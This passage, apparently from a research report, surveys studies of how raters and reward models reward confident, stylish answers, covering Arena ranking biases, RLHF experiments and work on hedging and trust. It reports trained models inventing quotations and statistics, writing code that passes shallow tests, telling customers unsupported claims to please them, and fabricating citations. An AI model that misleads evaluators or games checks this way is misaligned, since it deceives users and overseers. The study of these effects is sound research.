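Arena handles other biases in the same way, by adding a term for each one it discovers. In May 2026 it added two for a new type of contest, one to correct for voters' preference for the answer on the left and one for the advantage models have when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company. In June it started a ranking of agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. That ranking relies less on votes and more on behaviour, such as whether users download the resulting file, try again or express disapproval. An index added in October counts failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive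 claims to have finished a task. These measures reflect the quality of the work more closely than votes do, but a user who doesn't notice a mistake will still download the file.

### Whether style should count

A good reply to all of this is that style is part of what people want. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and headings help a toxicologist find the dose in a three-page answer. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Many requests have no factual answer. The uncorrected ranking is arguably the better guide to which chatbot people enjoy using, and LMSYS accepts that how a model says something is part of human preference.

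That defence works for a user choosing a chatbot for herself, but not for an overseer who takes a high rank as a sign that the answers are right. The corrected ranking only partly helps the overseer, because it still measures what people preferred.

The correction also can't establish why longer answers win. If voters simply like length, the length weight is a bias, and removing it makes the ranking fairer. But if voters like answers that show their reasoning step by step, and such answers are more often correct and happen to be longer, the votes could produce the same weight. The correction would then take credit away from the models that reason best. LMSYS gives this example and states that its analysis is observational, meaning that it uses answers as they happened to come. Separating the two explanations would require showing voters, at random, versions of an answer that differ in length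 but not in content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

The equation also corrects only for features that someone has chosen to count. The 2024 version counted headings and bold text, and the 2025 version added cheerfulness. Neither had a term for assertiveness, which led the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study to overlook nine in ten factual errors. A wrong answer written in a calm, neutral, confident tone would therefore keep its full advantage.

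A ranking that corrects for style uses the differences in style between two answers, so the correction shrinks to nothing when the answers look alike. The ChatGPT copies that Gudibande and colleagues built used lists where ChatGPT did, wrote at similar length and had the same authoritative tone. If they had been ranked against ChatGPT this way, the correction would have removed little, and most of the raters' approval would have counted as quality.

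## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers use comparisons like Arena's to train models as well as to rank them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly, or that another model predicts they would. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers overlooked most of the errors in assertive replies. A model trained on ratings like theirs could learn to make more of the kinds of errors people miss.

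### How approval becomes a training signal

RLHF usually starts with a model that has learned to answer questions by imitating examples. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r. The equation linking scores to choices is the same one Arena uses for its ranking, applied to single answers instead of whole models. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

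Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, which may take experts with plenty of time to settle; whether a person in a hurry approves it; and the reward model's score. The training algorithm uses only the score. The reward model learns from the judgments of people in a hurry, so it picks up their blind spots and adds mistakes of its own. People tend to notice when a language model exploits a mistake that only the scoring system makes, as when an early summarising program earned high marks on an automatic score with barely readable summaries. Nobody is likely to notice if the raters make the same mistake.

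Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much a bias among raters can grow. They were studying sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their first theorem covers any trait an answer can have. If training works ideally, then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

where β is how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a model has two equally likely replies to the toxicologist's question about the solvent, identical except that one cites an invented study. Raters who don't look the study up prefer that reply 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. With β at 5, training multiplies its odds by about 7.6, and the model now cites the invented study 88% of the time. If raters did look it up, and 60% of them preferred the other reply, the same training would cut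 the invented study to 12%.

The calculation also shows that training would not make invented studies more probable in a model that never produced them. Shapira and colleagues add that average scores can be misleading under strong training pressure, because a few bad answers with very high scores can outweigh many bad answers with low ones.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, which are automatic checks that run the program on a given input. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

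The researchers trained the reading model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, twice, once with a task-specific reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to build a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators' habits. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts.

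People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question with the passage on screen. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues had already excluded recruits who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model.

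| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In programming, the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 percentage points). If correctness stayed flat, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the task-specific reading run, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

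The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each set-up, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading set-ups and for nine of the ten programmers. With only ten people, though, the programming result barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

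The reading result depends heavily on the time limit. Evaluators had three minutes per question, but a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. They could search the passage for a phrase but otherwise had to rely on the model's argument, which would explain why they accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before the training. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so nobody knows how much of the increase would remain if evaluators had twenty minutes per question.

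In a smaller follow-up on 160 of the questions, the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, since it had not been rewarded for explaining well, and many evaluators chose "unsure". This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

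### Invented quotations and programs that passed simple tests

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had persuaded them. In the reading task, the model invented evidence even before training, but the evidence became more convincing afterwards. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. Before training, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and defended it with loose reasoning about subscriptions. After training, it chose the same answer but added what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists, dates and gains in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

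Before training, the model sometimes argued for answer A and ended up defending B, which evaluators noticed at once. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and had subtler errors, such as a cause that did not lead to the stated effect. In other cases it quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a reader who looked them up.

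Quotation marks, statistics and a consistent argument are style cues, but the programs won approval in a different way. They became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short blocks that each do one job) and more tangled branches. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic ran tests instead, typically three to five simple ones, and the wrong programs passed them. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator rejected it and approved the worse one. The trained model also wrote less code of the kind evaluators inspect first, such as a line that might read past the end of a list.

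So the programmers did check, but their check was too shallow and its result misled them. The reward had consisted of two simple tests, and the model became good at passing simple tests, including ones it had never seen. Automatic tests are therefore also vulnerable to this problem, because they measure correctness only for the parts of the program's task that they cover.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their detector did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

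### What the reading model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). When they ran the original code on the reading task, the general reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But their trained models each chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

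They traced this to the inputs. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to settle the question in about 86 to 88% of examples. The language model could not work out those answers, so it could only guess and then defend the guess. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not penalise a wrong guess and could only score how convincing the argument sounded.

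Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy and reward both rose during training. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

Their repairs changed several things at once, and they tested only one partial combination. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the gain. But even with the passages cut, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, since the new model, the new prompts, or both were enough to remove it. The repaired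 prompts also describe a check that marks quotations matching the passage, with instructions for the reward model to distrust the rest. Such a check would remove most of the benefit of inventing evidence, which had been the trained model's most striking tactic.

The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task. In a version posted on 1 December 2025, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

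That version included a reply from members of the original team, who stood by their conclusion. They said they had deliberately limited the reward model's access to the passage because real raters don't have time to read a long article for every answer they grade, and earlier oversight experiments had also withheld the passage from judges. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

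Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned any of this, and that judges in the earlier experiments had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The objection is fair, because the paper said it was studying a standard RLHF pipeline, and a reader would not have guessed that the grader had no access to the text in question. The situation the reply describes, in which the grader cannot check the answer, does matter for oversight. But a rater with three minutes can do some checking, which this reward model could not.

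### What the critique leaves standing

Wen and colleagues' results support two claims, which the critique affects very differently. One is that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The reading task is now poor evidence for that. Training with the general reward model had made the model more persuasive, but after one set of repairs it made the model more accurate. Nobody has rerun the task-specific version, but its reward model had the same blind spot, both when it learned from people's judgments and when it scored the arguments. The programming result is stronger evidence, though it rests on ten evaluators and a reward that consisted of two tests.

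The other claim is that evaluators given three minutes and a well-argued wrong answer accepted it about two times in three. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they did not test this. The faults they found have little bearing on it, because the evaluators had the whole passage in front of them regardless of what the model had seen. Chandna and colleagues also argue that a model has to fool the reward model before it can learn to fool people. That concerns how a model comes to write persuasive wrong arguments, which makes no difference to the person reading them. A model could also write them because someone asked it to.

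They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial products that learned from their users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

### Shopping assistants that could see the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of missing inputs by giving the model the relevant fact. It studied small Llama models acting as shopping assistants. A customer wants a certain feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product details. For the cheapest product, the researchers made the table show that the feature was present, show that it was absent, or leave it out, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF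 aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three kinds of scenario were equally common, so the table also shows how much a customer could rely on a "yes". The product data supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. During training, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that training had changed the model's claims much more than its internal estimate of the facts.

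Training also made literally true but misleading statements more common, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, these harmed customers' choices more than unsupported claims did. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, though, the training raised each kind of misleading language by only 8 to 10 points. A language model labelled the text in those scenarios, and when Liang and colleagues asked people to label the same kinds of text, the labellers agreed with one another only slightly.

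The shop was designed so that honesty would sometimes disappoint the customer, who gave a rating before they could find out whether the claim was true. This design made the effect more likely to appear. The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task also could not see whether the claim was true. When the reward did depend on the truth, as in Wen and colleagues' follow-up and Chandna and colleagues' repaired version, training made the models more accurate.

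### Reward models in 2026

These experiments all used small, old language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to current practice in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five publicly available reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. They gave each model the same answer in two forms, one direct and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Nothing else differed, so the comparison separates tone from content, which Hosking and colleagues' study of people could not do.

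All five reward models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the opposite of what a sensible reward model would do. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing between it and a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for dropping the hedge whether or not its answer was correct.

This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The corrected models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

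The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers, as Arena's voters did. Several newer ones had been trained not to, but they overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues expect this bias to be hard to remove with a simple correction because it is entangled with the content. They could not test for a preference for OpenAI's or Anthropic's style because they had no access to the word probabilities the test requires.

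Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (2026) reports that these models often give unsound reasons for picking the answer people preferred, even though written reasons should make such biases easier to spot. On three sets of comparisons, one model picked the preferred answer for unsound reasons at rates of 37% to 62%, and another at rates of 20% to 40%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro judging the reasons. The paper hypothesizes that training with such reward models goes wrong because the language model could learn to exploit superficial features behind their choices.

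None of this shows that the chatbots trained on these scores became more misleading, and the most direct recent attempt to find out was inconclusive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text fabricated 4.8% of their citations, and those with further training fabricated 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the others overall. Asking for a longer answer did not have as large an effect. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether they existed. It preferred the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more.

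We would expect that pattern if training had rewarded answers that look scholarly. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce citations on request, whether or not it knew any. Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that trains the same model under different rewards and counts the invented citations.

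## Experiments on how certain and how long an answer is

The assertive and cautious replies in Hosking and colleagues' study differed in content as well as tone. A more controlled test keeps the model's answer the same and changes only how certain the explanation sounds or how long it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, to find out whether readers can tell from a model's prose how likely its answer is to be right.

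### Readers' confidence and the model's own

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, its probabilities for the letters A to D show how strongly it favours the answer it picks. A model might give C only 46%, choose it because the other letters scored lower, and then explain the choice without showing the reader the 46% or any sign of doubt.

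Steyvers and colleagues used 350 exam questions each for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its short answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read the models' ordinary output for forty questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

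The researchers scored both the readers and the models on two measures. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the confidence estimates into bands and found the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each band. They then averaged these differences, weighting each band by the number of estimates in it. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in half the answers, and 60% of those are right. The reader is 50% confident in the other half, and 50% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's.

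The second measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and the readers' score.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of wording matched to the model's confidence |
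|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The calibration result depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted the full range of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a user would normally ask. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% would have looked overconfident in the experiment despite being right about the model in general. Even so, the calibration gap for GPT-4o mini was small. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, and readers could barely tell right answers from wrong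 ones. That gap is measured with AUC, which does not depend on the share of answers that are right.

People who saw exam questions also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Over both main experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model was right 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall. These figures imply they accepted roughly 78% of the model's wrong answers and 86% of its right ones. Most knew little about the subjects, and those who thought they knew more were not detectably better at judging the model.

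### Longer and more certain explanations

In the second experiment, 179 other people read answers in nine versions. Each version combined one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with one of three lengths (a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]"). The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the bare ones 9. Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so neither the length nor the stated certainty was related to whether the answer was right.

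Readers' confidence rose with each step in certainty and with each step in length. Length acted only as a style cue in this experiment, because the extra words did not help readers judge the answers. AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, with moderate evidence of no real difference.

The effect of certainty is harder to isolate, because the researchers got the hedged versions by asking the models to explain why they were not sure. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer, A, was that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5's short hedged version gave a muddled reason for doubting A and ended by naming D as correct. A reader who lost confidence after reading it was reacting to its content as well as its tone. The bare statements avoid this problem because they differ by only a word or two.

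Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models sound more certain than their own probabilities warrant. Human raters prefer detailed explanations, so RLHF may have rewarded them. Alternatively, a model that has already written an answer may then produce whatever text best fits it. The experiments did not test either guess.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to stated certainty, a developer could make the wording follow the model's own probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues tried a rule with two thresholds. For GPT-3.5, the wording would be "not sure" at a probability of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. They tested the rule on data from the second experiment rather than on new participants, keeping only the ratings where the reader happened to see the version the rule would have chosen.

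The last column of the table shows a clear improvement on both measures for all three models. It somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers picked the thresholds that scored best on the same ratings. But when they averaged over every threshold they had tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was still 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. In another experiment with 81 people, the models reworded their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching helped there too.

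Readers' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They could tell from the matched wording when to doubt the model, but they had no better answer themselves. An overseer can usually check a doubtful output, however, as the toxicologist can by looking up a citation.

The rule is also only as good as the probabilities it uses. The AUC was about 0.75, which means that in about a quarter of random pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the model was no more confident in the right answer. When a model is confidently wrong, wording matched to its confidence makes the mistake sound certain.

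### Wrong explanations and first-person hedges

An earlier experiment measured how often people follow a wrong explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims about topics on Wikipedia were true. Other crowd workers had written the claims to be hard to check. Sixteen people worked without help, and the rest saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation from ChatGPT, both, or two explanations arguing opposite sides.

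| | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy where the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy where the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

The explanation seems the best choice overall, because people who read it needed about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those who read the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Their accuracy was 35%, which means a false acceptance rate of 65%, since every claim was either true or false. That figure comes from only about 70 judgments.

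Participants said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, even where the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Si and colleagues did not vary the style of the explanations, so it is unclear how much of the error came from fluent prose rather than simply from being given a verdict. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but participants who saw both sides were no more accurate than those who had read the passages.

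Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a study where 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately themselves, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Some overreliance remained even with the first-person hedges.

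### Confidence that observers supply themselves

People may also attribute confidence to a machine that has expressed none. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Participants then guessed, from 0 to 100, how confident the agent was. The agent was described as either another person or a robot (a "computer algorithm" in one version). Only the description differed, because the same statistical procedure generated the accuracy and response times of both.

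In seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each, observers consistently rated a machine as more confident than a person. The difference also appeared on a general-knowledge quiz, and it shrank when the agents had to identify emotions. A final experiment manipulated what participants believed about the agents' ability and traced the difference to those beliefs.

These agents wrote no prose, so the result is about the effect of a source label, not of writing style. Colombatto and Fleming registered five of the seven experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots and their mistakes. Beliefs about AI have probably changed since then. If the effect persists, though, readers will judge a machine to be more certain than a colleague who writes the same neutral sentence, and adding a mild hedge to the machine's sentence may only cancel the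 difference.

### Certainty added in rewriting

Many AI outputs are rewrites of something a person wrote, such as a summary of a paper or a plain-language version of a medical report. The original author chose how certain to sound, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models preserve that level of certainty. In one example, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 attributed the space to the disease in its paraphrase.

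Five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrote the scientific ones as news and simplified the medical ones for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether either the rewrite or its source sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. People don't agree much on such judgments, but in a check with 129 annotators, GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts were closer to the consensus than the average annotator's.

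Depending on the model, 38% to 64% of scientific paraphrases changed the certainty of the claim, as did up to 75% of the news versions. By the same measure, 24% of human-written news sentences about the same findings changed it. Rates for the medical sentences were lower, from 13% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The changes had no meaningful correlation with how strongly the model itself supported the claim, so readers can't take added certainty as a sign that the model had more information.

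Models differed in whether they raised or lowered certainty more often. The full-size GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. In medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions about accuracy, made increases and decreases about equally common, but the models still changed certainty in about 40% of scientific rewrites.

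In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured how readers responded to rewritten texts, which Belem and colleagues did not do. They first passed the texts through a chain of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each call received the previous message and an instruction to pass on the important parts. Ten short texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, their certainty started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended near 4.4 for all ten.

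About 200 people then read a hedged text and an assertive one, either in the original or after the chain. These are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Confidence level appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

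Added certainty can't fully explain the gain in credibility, because the assertive text also gained credibility while becoming less certain. The original texts were deliberately extreme, and readers may simply have found them badly written. Readers apparently trusted a moderate, even tone, which the chain gave to every text regardless of the evidence behind it. They became no more willing to use sweeteners, so the effect on their behaviour may be small.

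Most documents go through far fewer than a hundred relays, but much of the damage can come early. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put a local news article through the same process, the hedged statements they tracked had a half-life of one step. Readers did notice that the final version, about a quarter of the original length, was less informative. For the sweetener texts, however, readers judged the new level of confidence more appropriate than the original one.

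### A confident machine that people did not follow

A more confident answer is not always more persuasive. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people true and deceptive written accounts of events such as car accidents. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each account on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants rated the accounts on an identical slider. They learned that the detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

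The more confidently the detector rated someone as lying, the further people's verdicts were from its rating. This reduced their accuracy, with the better detector reaching an AUC of 0.90 on its own and the people using it only 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people trust their own ability to spot lies, tend to assume honesty, and worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

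The distance between two sliders is an awkward measure of rejection, however, because it can grow with the detector's confidence even when a person ignores the detector. Someone who always answers +25, because most people tell the truth, ends up 30 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 70 points from a confident one at −45. For accounts the detector rates as true, at +5 or +45, her distance is 20 points either way. In the experiment, too, distances grew with confidence for accusations and stayed about level for verdicts of truth. The participants did use the detector to some extent, since they did much better with the accurate version, but a general inclination to believe people could explain much of the result.

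PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* notes that the participants' verdicts had no consequences, and the detector expressed its confidence on a slider rather than in words. The study still shows a limit to the earlier findings. Steyvers and colleagues' readers mostly had no opinion about the exam questions, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. People judging whether a stranger is lying usually have an opinion already, and they may keep it however high the detector's stated confidence is.

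### Hedging as a remedy

These experiments suggest that hedging reduces overreliance, but it also makes people less likely to accept correct answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that low or poorly calibrated confidence led people to reject accurate AI suggestions. People also found the system more useful when its confidence was high, which gives developers a commercial reason not to hedge.

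A hypothetical example shows why the placement of hedges matters more than their number. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and readers who can't judge the content accept 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones.

| | No hedges | Every answer hedged | Hedges on 12 wrong and 8 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 72 | 48 | 69.6 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 18 | 12 | 14.4 |
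| False acceptance rate | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Right answers lost for each wrong one avoided | – | 4 | 0.7 |

Hedging every answer gives the lowest false acceptance rate, but readers then lose four right answers for each wrong one they avoid, and the answers they accept are still right 80% of the time. In a study that reported only the false acceptance rate, hedging everything would therefore look like the best policy. Readers lose far fewer right answers when the hedges fall mostly on wrong ones. How much a lost right answer matters depends on what the reader does next. An overseer who checks everything she doubts loses only time, but if every paragraph is hedged, the hedges don't help her choose what to check.

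A well-placed hedge also has to reach the reader. A second model that summarises the answer may remove it, as Belem and colleagues' rewrites often did. Training may keep the first model from writing it at all if the reward model penalises hedging, as the ones Fein and colleagues tested did.

Steyvers and colleagues tested only questions with a single short answer, where one number can express the model's confidence. The reply to the toxicologist contains dozens of claims, each with its own chance of being wrong. If it had a single "I'm not sure" at the top, she would not know which claims to check.

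## Experiments on source labels and track records

A reader who can't tell from the wording whether an answer is right may still know something about its source. The toxicologist might have seen the model answer similar questions before, or she might see a banner labeling the text as machine-written. In experiments with chatbots, people have used a source's record well only when somebody told them the correct answers. Reactions to labels vary across experiments. Some find that people mark text down when they believe AI wrote it, while others find that people follow a machine's advice more readily than another person's.

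### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. Participants answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the advisor might be wrong. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

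The fifth conversation measured how much trust the adviser had earned. In it, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, with 420 students, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the adviser accepted a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants' final answers to the fifth question matched the adviser's.

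| | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident participants, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident participants, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident participants, bare hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Confident participants, bare hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

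Without ground-truth feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% was within chance. With feedback, people followed the good adviser much more than the bad one, though unsure participants still followed the bad one 61% of the time after watching it fail four times in a row. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they had noticed the failures. People acted on the advice despite their low opinion of its source, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' distinction between trust and overreliance.

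People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, where participants felt sure of their own answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right adviser. But participants who had resisted a wrong answer did not become more sceptical of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

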